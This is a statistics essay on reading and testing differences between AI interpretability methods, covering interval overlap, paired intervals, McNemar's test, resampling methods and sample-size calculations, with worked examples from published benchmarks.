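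The rule that separate intervals imply a significant difference has an apparent exception. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, compares a group of ten observations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a group of a hundred with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10. The 95% intervals do not overlap, yet the p-value is 0.35. The test behind this p-value assumes both groups have the same spread, so it replaces the standard errors used for the intervals with a pooled one. A test that keeps the original standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.005.

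### How strict the check is

When the two standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch have means 2z standard errors apart. Dividing that gap by SE_diff gives the test statistic,

z · √(2 / (1 − ρ)).

The table applies this formula to independent samples and to a correlation of 0.8, using the normal approximation.

| Two intervals that just touch | Test statistic, independent samples | p-value, independent samples | Test statistic, correlation 0.8 |
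|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 standard error (68%) | 1.41 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 76% | 1.66 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| 83.4% | 1.96 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 0.02 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 2.77 | 0.006 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 3.64 | 0.0003 | 8.1 |

A reader who requires 90% intervals not to overlap is therefore applying roughly a 2% test, even when the samples are independent. Touching intervals would match a 5% test if they were set at about the 83% level, and a 10% test at about the 76% level.

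MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, confirmed these figures by simulation. They repeatedly drew two samples from the same population, so that any difference between them was due to chance, and counted how often the confidence intervals did not overlap. In a typical run of 10,000 repetitions, this happened 2.0% of the time with 90% intervals and 0.5% with 95% intervals. Across 48 populations with skewed distributions, intervals of about 84% almost always came closest to matching a 5% test. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, had found a similar level for symmetric intervals.

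The overlap check misses significant differences across a wide range of gaps. Wolfe and Hanley (2002), in *If we're so different, why do we keep overlapping?*, put this range at 2.83 to 4 standard errors for 95% intervals with equal standard errors and independent samples. The check needs twice as many observations as a significance test to detect the same gap. Ryan and Leadbetter's calculations show this for proportions of 65% and 40%. The difference becomes significant with 30 people in each group, but the intervals overlap until each group has more than 57.

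Checking for overlap is even stricter when the two methods' results are positively correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, 90% intervals that just touch correspond to a test statistic of 5.2. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur about once in five million studies. The overlap check then needs ten times as many models as the test to detect the same difference. Armstrong and Poirier calculate that a difference can be significant at the 5% level even when two 95% intervals of equal width share nearly half their length at a correlation of 0.5, or more than 80% at 0.95.

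Zhong and colleagues remark that their AI coding agent's gains over RelP are largely within the overlap of the confidence intervals. On car-buying models without explanations, RelP scored 80.6% and the agent's final variant scored 82.7%, with intervals of about ±3.5 and ±3.3. The variant would have needed a lead of 6.8 points for the intervals to separate. If its true lead were 2 points, a lead that large would appear in about 1 in 20 studies with independent samples. At a correlation of 0.8, it would appear in about 1 in 10,000, because the observed lead would usually be close to 2 points. The intervals were almost certain to overlap whether or not the gain was real, so the overlap is not evidence for or against it.

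### Better rules for reading published intervals

Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives a less strict rule than requiring no overlap. Two 95% intervals indicate a difference at the 5% level when they overlap by no more than about half the average arm, where an arm is the distance from the mean to one end of the interval. The exact figure for large samples of equal size is 0.59. Cumming found the rule accurate enough when each sample has at least ten observations and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other. By the same geometry, an overlap of half an arm between 90% intervals indicates a difference at the 10% level. For the 5% level, Cumming allows 90% intervals to overlap by only a quarter of an arm.

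Another common shortcut is to check whether one method's mean lies inside the other's interval. This is too lenient for independent samples, because when each mean sits exactly at the end of the other's 95% interval, the p-value is about 0.17. The shortcut matches the test when the correlation is 0.5, but a reader who knows the correlation can run the test directly.

The half-arm rule applies only to independent samples, and Cumming rules out using intervals on two correlated means to assess their difference. That is stricter than necessary when the correlation is certain to be positive, because SE_diff is then smaller than the rule assumes. A difference that passes the rule is still significant, and one that fails may be significant too.

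In Pando's unfaithful setup, the intervals of RelP and the baseline overlap by 0.7 points, about a third of an arm. The simple overlap check is inconclusive here, but the difference is significant at the 10% level under the half-arm rule. The two methods' scores are very likely positively correlated, since both methods score above 94% on the shallowest trees and 61% or lower on the deepest.

Researchers can also draw intervals designed for comparison. In *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, Goldstein and Healy (1995) designed them for tables of school performance, where readers choose which schools to compare. They set the bar lengths so that, averaged over the possible pairs, the bars for two equally good schools would not overlap at a chosen rate, such as 5%. At that rate, for two independent means with equal standard errors, each bar extends 1.39 standard errors on either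 side of the mean, which gives the 83.4% interval in the table.

No single length suits every pair, however, because the right length depends on the correlation and on the ratio of the standard errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the interval that matches a 5% test is a 46% interval, which would give a very misleading picture of the uncertainty in either score. Cumming also objects that readers will probably assume any error bar is a 95% interval.

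Armstrong and Poirier suggest running the proper test on every pair first, then finding the confidence level at which interval overlap best matches the results. In an experiment where American partisans chose which of two students should get a scholarship, overlap of the 95% intervals failed to match the test results for 7 of 30 comparisons, while any level between 81.7% and 86.3% matched all 30. In a second dataset, on how voters place political parties, overlap of the 90% intervals failed to match 15 of 78 tests, and the best level, 76.6%, still failed to match five. The procedure helps authors who want to publish a readable chart, but a reader can't apply it without the test results.

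### How researchers misread error bars

Many working scientists believe that overlapping confidence intervals mean there is no significant difference. Cumming notes that Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, found more than 60 articles in health science journals that judged significance by overlap.

Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. The task was to move the means until the difference was just significant at the 5% level. The results from 473 respondents suggested that many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or appreciate that it matters whether the two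 means are independent or come from repeated measurements of the same people. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact error rates may not apply to all researchers, but they had published in fields that use error bars constantly.

At the 5% level, requiring that error bars not overlap is too strict for 95% confidence intervals, which just touch at a p-value of 0.006, and too lenient for bars of one standard error, which just touch at 0.16. Cumming's rule for standard error bars is that the gap between their ends should be at least one standard error for the 5% level and two for the 1% level.

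In Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo found that when AI developers plot error bars, they almost always show one standard error on either side, often without a label. A reader who takes these for 95% intervals will see clear winners that the data don't support. Pando's intervals are wide and labelled, so readers can easily make the opposite mistake and treat overlap as proof that a gain is noise.

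### When the overlap check is enough

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is useful because it requires only published figures, and if they don't overlap, the difference is also significant by the ordinary test. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics*, a study of German insurance claims, shows average health costs as bars with 95% intervals and treats separate intervals as evidence of a difference. It notes that this is more conservative than a t-test and reports the formal tests in an appendix.

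Schenker and Gentleman show that the overlap check rejects the null hypothesis too rarely when there is no difference, and that it misses more real differences than a standard test does. They conclude that analysts should use it for formal testing only if they know its deficiencies and lack the information for a better procedure. Payton and colleagues likewise recommend it when no standard test is available.

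In Pando's table, the intervals for RelP and the baseline don't overlap when the model gives no explanation, which is enough to establish RelP's lead. The same holds for any other pair with separate intervals, provided the intervals include the right sources of variation. The ±0.5 for the coding agent's final variant probably doesn't include them, so a gap between two such intervals would be weak evidence of a real difference.

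Overlapping confidence intervals are never enough to show that two methods perform equally well. In the invented example with five models, the two intervals were almost identical, but B beat A on every model.

Arawjo suggests that some extra strictness may be justified in AI evaluation because benchmarks are noisy measures of the abilities they are meant to test. This has some merit, since published intervals leave out a lot of variation. But how much strictness the overlap check adds depends on the correlation between the methods, which is unrelated to how flawed the benchmark is. The check is strictest when two methods share the same models and pipeline, which is also when many of the benchmark's errors cancel out of the difference. Anyone who wants a stricter standard can test the difference at the 1% level, which makes the standard clear to readers.

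### Comparing "significant" with "not significant"

Overlapping confidence intervals usually lead readers to miss differences. A related mistake is to claim a difference that the data don't support, by concluding that one method is better than another because only the first beats a baseline significantly.

Pando's no-explanation scores are an example of this. If a reader calculates 90% intervals for the leads over the baseline and treats all the scores as independent, RelP's lead is 4.7 ± 3.1 points, which is significant, and the gradient method's lead is 2.9 ± 3.2, which isn't. On the same assumption, the difference between the two leads is 1.8 ± 3.0 points, an interval that easily includes zero, so these results don't justify reporting that RelP works and the gradient method doesn't.

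*When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, explains the mistake with two imaginary drugs that are equally effective. Each is tested against a placebo in a trial so small that it has only a 50% chance of detecting the benefit. If the trials are independent, there is a 50% chance that exactly one drug will show a significant benefit. In a benchmark, both methods are usually compared with the same baseline, so a baseline score that is low by chance makes both look better. If the three scores are independent and equally noisy, the chance that exactly one method shows a significant gain falls to about a third, so equally good methods would still often appear to differ.

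Conversely, two methods can both beat the baseline significantly even though one is far better than the other, because a p-value depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* (McCormack, Vandermeer and Allan, 2013) describes medical researchers who published opposite conclusions from very similar data because they relied on significance thresholds. Someone could make the same mistake about transfer by concluding that a gain shrank because it was significant on car-buying models but not on film models.

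In each case, the solution is to estimate the difference directly. For RelP and the gradient method, this means computing a confidence interval for the 1.8-point gap between them, taking into account that both methods ran on the same 240 models.

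## Calculating the interval for the difference between two methods

When two methods run on the same models, an analyst can calculate a single interval from the differences between their scores. The procedure below does this for RelP and the gradient method.

1. List the units that both methods share. In Pando these are the finetuned models, 240 in each setup.
2. Put each model's two scores side by side, and drop any model that lacks one of them.
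3. Subtract one score from the other, always in the same direction, to get one paired difference per model.
4. Compute the mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d of the n differences. The interval is d̄ ± t* · s_d/√n.

The subtraction has to use whole models rather than the 21,600 individual predictions, because predictions about one model are clustered.

Zhong and colleagues describe their design as suited to paired comparisons, but their tables only have intervals for individual methods, so readers have to calculate the interval for the difference between two methods themselves.

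### Why subtracting reduces the uncertainty

Write a and b for the two methods' scores on a unit, and d = b − a for the difference. The variance of a difference is

Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

The covariance equals r times the product of the two standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the methods' scores across units. Dividing everything by n turns the variances into squared standard errors:

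SE_diff² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B.

The overlap check is based on this formula, with r, calculated from the scores on individual units, as the estimate of ρ. In the invented example with five models, each method has a standard error of about 7.4 points, but because r is 0.999, the standard error of the difference is only 0.3 points.

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller works through this case and reports a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

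The correlation r is usually positive because methods tend to agree about which units are hard. Miller expects this even for unrelated language models answering the same questions. In Pando, both methods also use the same ten labelled examples, which may happen to reveal or hide the rule, and the same GPT-5.1 reads them. Randomness in GPT-5.1's predictions lowers r, because a lucky guess for one method doesn't make a lucky guess for the other more likely. This noise therefore adds to both variances but not to the covariance.

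r can be negative if one method does well where the other fails. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct interval to report.

### The two-point gain on car-buying models

On the 80 car-buying models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues report 80.7 ± 3.7 for RelP and 82.7 ± 3.3 for the coding agent's final variant. (Another of their tables gives RelP 80.6.) Both half-widths are the same multiple of their standard errors, so the half-width for the difference is

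√(3.7² + 3.3² − 2r × 3.7 × 3.3).

| Correlation r | 90% interval for the two-point gain |
|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | −2.9 to +6.9 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 to +5.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 to +3.6 |

These are calculations from the published figures. The first row uses the slightly smaller t multiplier for two independent samples. The interval excludes zero only if r exceeds about 0.84, or about 0.89 for a 95% interval, and the paper doesn't report r.

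Some of the correlation comes from tree depth. RelP's accuracy on car-buying models is 99.3% at depth 1, 91.2% at depth 2 and 72.3% at depth 3, which implies about 60% at depth 4. If depth has a similar effect on the final variant, and the two methods' scores are unrelated among models of the same depth, r would be about 0.6. For r to be 0.84, the scores would also have to have a correlation of about 0.6 among models of the same depth.

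That is plausible, given the shared rules and examples, but GPT-5.1's randomness limits r. Zhong and colleagues report that the same code scored 83.5% in one quick test and 77.3% in another, with four models in each test. If a gap of that size is typical, the noise in one model's score has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and r can't exceed about 0.8. But they cite this pair of runs as an example of high variance, so it may well exaggerate the noise. They also don't explain the ±0.5% for 40 models. If it is the standard deviation between repeated runs, the noise is only about 3 points per model, and r can't exceed 0.97.

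So r could be on either side of 0.84, and the published figures don't settle whether the accuracy gain is distinguishable from zero. (That the final variant came out of a search through 78 versions is a separate problem.)

The gain in field F1 is better supported than the gain in accuracy. The final variant scores 85.0 ± 3.4 against RelP's 80.1 ± 4.7, and the same calculation gives an interval that excludes zero whenever r exceeds 0.30. In Pando's main results, depth explains roughly 44% of the variance in RelP's F1, so depth alone would probably raise r above 0.30. This supports Zhong and colleagues' description of the F1 gains as more robust than the accuracy gains.

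### Finding r in the released files

Zhong and colleagues provide cached results in Pando's code repository, so the missing correlation is easy to compute for many pairs of methods. The analysis needs no graphics processor or paid access to GPT-5.1. The results have a folder for each finetuned model, with a file in it for each method. Each file holds predictions on all 100 inputs, so the analyst first removes the ten or so that the method saw, then computes the accuracy on the rest. The analyst then matches the two methods' accuracies by model and calculates r, the paired differences and the interval.

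This would settle the question for RelP and the gradient method, but it may not for the final variant, because the repository's list of methods doesn't include it. The repository has a script that redraws the chart of the coding agent's progress, but that chart needs only average scores. If the cached results omit the final variant, someone would have to run that variant again. The paper says snapshots of ten milestone versions, including the final one, will be released, and the finetuned models are already public.

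A new run could also repeat each method several times to show how much of the variation comes from GPT-5.1's randomness. Without a new run, the correlation between RelP and the gradient method on the same car-buying models would be a reasonable substitute. The final variant uses RelP's scores as an input, so its correlation with RelP may be higher.

### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong items

The t interval suits Pando because each model's score is a percentage and there are at least 80 models. When each independent unit is a single item scored right or wrong, McNemar's test is simpler. It uses only the items on which the two methods disagree.

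In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, better at detecting medical emergencies in patient messages. The model detected 65 of 144 hazards unaided. One method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They computed this vector from the average difference between hazards the model had detected and hazards it had missed. At the highest strength they tried, steering made the model detect 19 of the hazards it had missed, but also miss 4 it had detected.

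| | Detected with steering | Missed with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected without steering | 61 | 4 | 65 |
| Missed without steering | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 80 | 64 | 144 |

The detection rate rose from 45.1% to 55.6%. If steering made no difference on average, each of the 23 changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. McNemar's statistic, with the usual correction for small counts, is

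(|19 − 4| − 1)² / (19 + 4) = 8.5,

which gives a p-value of 0.0035. An exact calculation with 23 coin flips gives 0.0026. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from different patients would have given 0.075. (Basu and colleagues don't report a test for this comparison, so all three p-values are calculations from their counts.)

The same table also gives a 95% interval for the gain. With g gains and l losses among n items, the standard error of the difference is √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n, or 3.2 points here, so the interval is 10.4 ± 6.3 points.

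The test only compares steering with no steering, so it can't show that this particular vector was responsible. Basu and colleagues didn't run a random vector at the same strength. At half the strength, steering with a random vector caught six fewer hazards than no steering, which is some evidence that the direction matters. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless messages, so it doesn't show whether steering caused more false alarms.

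McNemar's test also gives the smallest lead that can be significant on a short test set. If one method wins on k items and loses on none, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^k, which first falls below 0.05 at k = 6. On one of MIB's 50-question multiple-choice sets, a method therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 12 percentage points, to reach that threshold, even if the two methods agree on every other question. The test assumes that items are independent, so it isn't suitable for Pando's individual predictions.

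### Bootstrap, permutation and mixed-effects methods

The t interval and McNemar's test cover averages and counts, but some benchmark scores are neither. For example, a probe's AUC depends on how all the test examples rank against one another, so there are no per-example AUCs to subtract.

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two methods. The analyst must resample whole clusters, such as a finetuned model with all its predictions, from the original data with replacement. The analyst then scores both methods on the same sample, to preserve the pairing, and records the difference. After 10,000 repeats, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences form a 90% interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, and it is unreliable with only a few clusters.

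For simple right-or-wrong scores, the choice of calculation makes little difference. Wang proves that the direct variance formula, the bootstrap and the sign test (essentially McNemar's test without the continuity correction) give nearly the same answer. In the steering example, the gain is 3.2 standard errors from zero by the direct formula and 3.1 by the sign test.

A permutation test is useful when there are few units and the differences may be far from normally distributed. If two methods are interchangeable, swapping their labels on any model only changes the sign of that model's difference. The analyst flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The invented example has differences of 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only the all-positive and all-negative ones produce an average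 that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

A paired t-test on the same five numbers gives a p-value of 0.003. The value can be this small because the t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which five observations can't confirm. A permutation test of this kind can't reach the 5% level with only five units. With Pando's 80 or 240 models, the two tests should agree closely, and the t interval is more convenient because it also shows the size of the gain.

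Mixed-effects models suit more complicated designs. They describe each score as a sum of parts, for example

score = average + effect of the method + effect of the finetuned model + noise,

and treat the finetuned models as a random sample. With two methods and one score each on every model, this gives the same result as the paired t interval. It becomes worthwhile when a study compares many methods at once, when some scores are missing, or when items, training seeds and judges all vary.

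The added flexibility allows more kinds of mistakes. If a study runs each method five times on every model, the equation also needs a random term for how much one method's advantage varies from model to model. Without that term, the software treats the five runs as independent evidence, and the interval is too narrow.

### How much pairing and averaging help

Wang measured paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests with right-or-wrong answers. For many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was close to the variance of one model's score. The unpaired formula would give about twice that, so the typical correlation between two models' scores was around 0.5.

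Wang explains this with a simple model of question difficulty. Suppose two models have the same chance of answering each question correctly, and this chance averages p across questions. If the chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard, the total variance of one answer is p(1 − p). Half of this comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in the answers. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels the differences between questions, but the randomness from both models adds up, so the variance of the difference is also p(1 − p).

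The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the noise is closer to what unrelated answers would give. By contrast, two entries on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified differed less than expected because one apparently applied a fixed filter to the other's output instead of generating new answers.

A correlation of 0.5 would give an interval of −1.5 to +5.5 for the two-point gain on car-buying models. But Wang's data came from language models answering questions, not from interpretability methods. A correlation of 0.5 is probably too low for Pando, because each Pando score averages 90 predictions from one guessed rule and the planned differences in depth raise the correlation.

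Wang's model of difficulty also implies that averaging repeated answers can help a great deal once scores are paired. Pairing removes most of the variation due to question difficulty, and much of what remains is prediction noise, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models with about 50% accuracy needs a difference of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

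In another example, Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a z-score of 1.7 (a p-value of about 0.09). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5 (a p-value of about 0.0005), but this compares two stretches of training, so it is weaker evidence about any single checkpoint.

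How much averaging helps on Pando depends on how noisy GPT-5.1 is. With 80 models, noise of 9 points per model would contribute about ±2.3 points to the 90% interval for a difference, which is more than the disputed gain. Averaging five runs would reduce this to about ±1.0. If the noise is only 3 points, it would contribute about ±0.8, and repeated runs would change little.

Averaging over runs stops helping once prediction noise is small compared with data noise, the real variation in the gain from one unit to the next. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, but data noise dominated at 0.2. Averaging would have helped much less at 0.2, although the total noise was about the same. Averaging makes no difference for a method with no randomness, such as Pando's nearest-neighbour program, which returns the same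 score every time. It also can't remove luck that all the runs share, such as which ten examples GPT-5.1 was given.

Measuring the two kinds of noise separately also requires a correction when there are few repeats, because the estimate otherwise counts leftover prediction noise as data noise. Wang found that with five answers per question on the maths test MATH-500, the uncorrected estimate of the data noise was off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

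An average may also be the wrong thing to measure. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while model B always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a reliable checker can recognise correct answers and both models can try many times, A eventually solves every problem while B still solves only half. An auditor who can generate many candidate rules for a model and test them on new inputs is in a similar position, so the average accuracy of one guess is a poor guide to which method to use.

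### When a paper reports only separate intervals

Without unit-level scores, a reader can still ask how large r would have to be for a difference to be significant. If the lead is D and the two half-widths are h_A and h_B, the interval for the difference excludes zero when r exceeds

(h_A² + h_B² − D²) / (2 · h_A · h_B).

The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.30 above come from this formula. The next table applies it to other pairs of methods in Pando's no-explanation setup, using the published 90% intervals over 240 models.

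| Comparison | Lead (points) | Interval at r = 0 | Interval at r = 0.5 | Interval at r = 0.8 | Excludes zero if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP over baseline | 4.7 | 1.6 to 7.8 | 2.5 to 6.9 | 3.3 to 6.1 | any r |
| Gradient over baseline | 2.9 | −0.3 to 6.1 | 0.6 to 5.2 | 1.5 to 4.3 | 0.17 |
| RelP over gradient | 1.8 | −1.2 to 4.8 | −0.4 to 4.0 | 0.4 to 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Logit lens over baseline | −0.4 | −3.7 to 2.9 | −2.7 to 1.9 | −1.9 to 1.1 | 0.98 (for a deficit) |

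The reader then needs a plausible range for r, and should choose it before seeing which values give a significant result. The published averages by depth imply a correlation of about 0.5 for each of these pairs, even if the scores are unrelated among models of the same depth, so 0.5 is a sensible lower limit. GPT-5.1's randomness makes values close to 1 unlikely.

Over that range, the gradient method's lead over the baseline is significant at the 10% level, although it wasn't when the calculation treated the scores as independent. RelP's lead over the gradient method is probably significant too, since a correlation of only about 0.25 among models of the same depth would raise r to 0.65. The logit lens doesn't differ significantly from the baseline at any likely value of r. Whether the final variant's two-point gain over RelP is significant depends on where r falls within the plausible range,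 so it is safer to report the threshold of 0.84 without drawing a conclusion.

With right-or-wrong items, the published totals can narrow the range of possible results further. Basu and colleagues did this when they compared weak steering with a random vector of the same strength. Steering corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and the random vector corrected 7, but they assumed nothing about how many hazards both had corrected. If the random vector corrected all five that steering did, the methods disagree on two hazards and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.48. If no hazard was corrected by both, the methods disagree on twelve and the p-value is 0.77. Basu and colleagues therefore report that p is at least 0.48 whatever the overlap, which rules out a significant difference without using the results on individual patients.

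## Deciding what gain matters and how much data is needed to detect it

Researchers need to choose the smallest gain that would matter, ideally before they see any results, because an interval for the difference between two methods doesn't show whether a gain is worth having. The choice depends on how people will use the method, but it helps to compare the gain with what simple baselines achieve, the best attainable score, and the resources the gain requires.

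### Simple baselines and costs

The tree vote, which takes a vote among random trees that fit the ten labelled examples, is the strongest simple baseline in Pando, with 77.1% accuracy in the no-explanation setup. RelP leads it by only 2.6 points. By the formula in the previous section, the interval for that lead excludes zero if the two methods' scores correlate above 0.27, so the lead is probably real.

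The tree vote beats the black-box baseline by two points, which means that a new method could gain as much without revealing anything about the model's internals. An auditor couldn't run the tree vote on an ordinary model, though, because it is built for tree-shaped rules and takes its candidate thresholds from the test inputs.

The coding agent's final variant raises this problem because it gives GPT-5.1 help that neither RelP nor the black-box baseline had in the main comparison. Along with the RelP scores, GPT-5.1 gets a list of simple one-field rules that a program has fitted to the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues note that this resembles the tree vote. GPT-5.1 also gets a rewritten prompt, with instructions to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. To find out how much of the variant's gain comes from the model's internals, someone would have to give the baseline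 the same prompt, along with candidate rules chosen without RelP's scores.

The search for this variant took 25.5 hours and about $600 in API credits. If the two-point gain is real, an auditor who predicts 90 decisions will get 1.8 more of them right, at a cost of more than $300 per extra correct prediction. Over 10,000 decisions, that cost falls to $3.

Labelling more examples is another way to raise accuracy. When GPT-5.1 gets only three labelled examples, RelP leads the black-box baseline by about ten points in the no-explanation and unfaithful setups. As the number of examples rises to 50, all the methods improve and the gaps between them narrow. RelP is therefore most useful when an auditor can make very few queries.

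### Where there is room to improve

Pando's averages mix easy rules, on which most methods do well, with rules so hard that none do. The table shows the no-explanation results by tree depth. The last two columns are calculated from the published means. The final column is RelP's lead divided by the gap between the black-box baseline and 100%.

| Depth | Black-box baseline (%) | Tree vote (%) | RelP (%) | RelP's lead over baseline (points) | Share of the gap closed |
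|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 2 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 6.4 | 18% |
| 4 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 3.6 | 8% |
| All | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 4.7 | 19% |

The ceiling is 100% because Zhong and colleagues test only inputs on which the model follows its rule, so anyone who knew the exact rule would always be right. But ten examples rarely determine the exact rule. In one depth-1 case, the examples show that the model outputs yes for a car that gets 30 miles per gallon and no for one that gets 35. GPT-5.1 estimates a threshold of 32 and gets 97% of the held-out decisions right.

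With RelP's help, GPT-5.1 names the right field for every depth-1 model and rarely adds a wrong one. Most of the missing 3.4 points must therefore come from thresholds, so a method that only identifies fields could improve accuracy very little at this depth. Accuracy at depth 4 could in principle improve a lot, but even RelP is less than two points ahead of the nearest-neighbour program, which scores 59.0%.

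Two methods with the same average gain can therefore differ greatly in practical value. A method that beat RelP by eight points at depth 3 and matched it elsewhere would have the same two-point average gain as a method that beat it by two points at every depth. Someone who expects to audit models with three-field rules should strongly prefer the first method.

### Why field F1 separates methods more than accuracy does

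RelP's lead over the black-box baseline is much larger in field F1 (16.8 points) than in accuracy (4.7 points), mainly because identifying the right fields is much easier than recovering the whole rule. A tree of depth d uses d fields but has 2^d − 1 decision points, so a depth-4 tree has 15 decision points over four fields. RelP's scores indicate which fields matter but don't directly show where the thresholds are.

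At depth 4, 81% of the fields that GPT-5.1 names with RelP's help are correct, compared with 50% for the baseline. With RelP, GPT-5.1 also finds 46% of the true fields, compared with 28%. This is a large improvement, but a rule that misses about half the fields and guesses the thresholds of the rest still predicts poorly. RelP's lead in F1 grows from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4, while its lead in accuracy peaks at depths 2 and 3.

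Accuracy also has a narrower useful range. The answers are roughly balanced between yes and no, so a program that always gives the more common answer among the ten examples already scores about 48%.

F1 scores vary more between models than accuracy does, but RelP's lead is enough larger in F1 to outweigh this. If we treat the two methods' scores as independent, the lead is about 2.5 standard errors in accuracy and 5.8 in F1. A study using F1 would therefore need only about a fifth as many models to detect the lead as one using accuracy.

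F1 suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on, say, the user's authorisation, but accuracy is better for one who needs to predict those decisions. F1 also favours methods like RelP that produce a score for each field, and revealing thresholds would not raise a method's F1. Researchers should choose between the two measures before seeing which one favours their method.

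### Floors, ceilings and headroom for probes

Probe scores also need reference points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score attainable from a restricted set of simple information, which the researcher specifies. The ceiling is the best score attainable from everything the model receives as input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

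U = (R²(probe) − R²(floor)) / (R²(ceiling) − R²(floor)),

where R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions explain.

Suppose two probes both have an R² of 0.6. If the first has a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, it recovers 0.1/0.4, or 25% of the headroom. If the second has a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, it recovers 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Probes with different scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. Garg tested scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells, and its probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. With floors of 0.60 and 0.13, the probe recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

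Garg then rechecked four well-known claims about language models: Gurnee and Tegmark's on places and dates, Li and colleagues' on the board game Othello, Marks and Tegmark's on truth, and Chen and colleagues' on user attributes. The floors for places, truth and user attributes come from predictors that see only character or word sequences in the text. The Othello floor comes from a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but not which discs later flipped. Scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies.

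| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70% to 77% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −17% to 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
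| User's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | too little headroom to tell |

The worldwide map passes the check, but the New York map fails because borough names and numbers in the text predict locations about as well as the probes do. For Othello, the evidence is strong when the probe labels squares relative to the player about to move, but a linear probe for black and white does worse than a record of who placed each disc. The truth probes do well when transferred to a new kind of statement. Within the number-comparison datasets, though, predictions from the wording alone are 97 to 99% accurate, so a high probe score there means little. The user probes are also barely more accurate than predictions from the wording, because the people in these conversations are characters written to reveal the attribute being probed.

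The result depends on the choice of floor. When the Othello floor included only the move number and the square's position, the linear black-and-white probe recovered 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg therefore recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several increasingly informative floors when no single one is clearly right.

The percentages for language models are also approximate. Garg couldn't estimate most of their ceilings and set them to 1, which understates the recovered share if the true ceiling is lower. But a better text-only predictor would raise the floor and reduce the share. When the headroom is tiny, the ratio becomes unstable, so it is better to compare the raw scores. For age, one kind of probe scored 0.98 and another 0.96, but their shares of the headroom were 11% and −78%.

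### How many models or items a study needs

Suppose researchers decide that a gain of δ points matters. They plan to run both methods on n models and call the gain significant if the 90% interval for the mean paired difference excludes zero. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n, and the observed gain must exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant.

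If the true gain were exactly that large, about half of all such studies would miss it, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a gain of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

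δ = (1.645 + 0.84) · s/√n.

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 6.2 · s²/δ².

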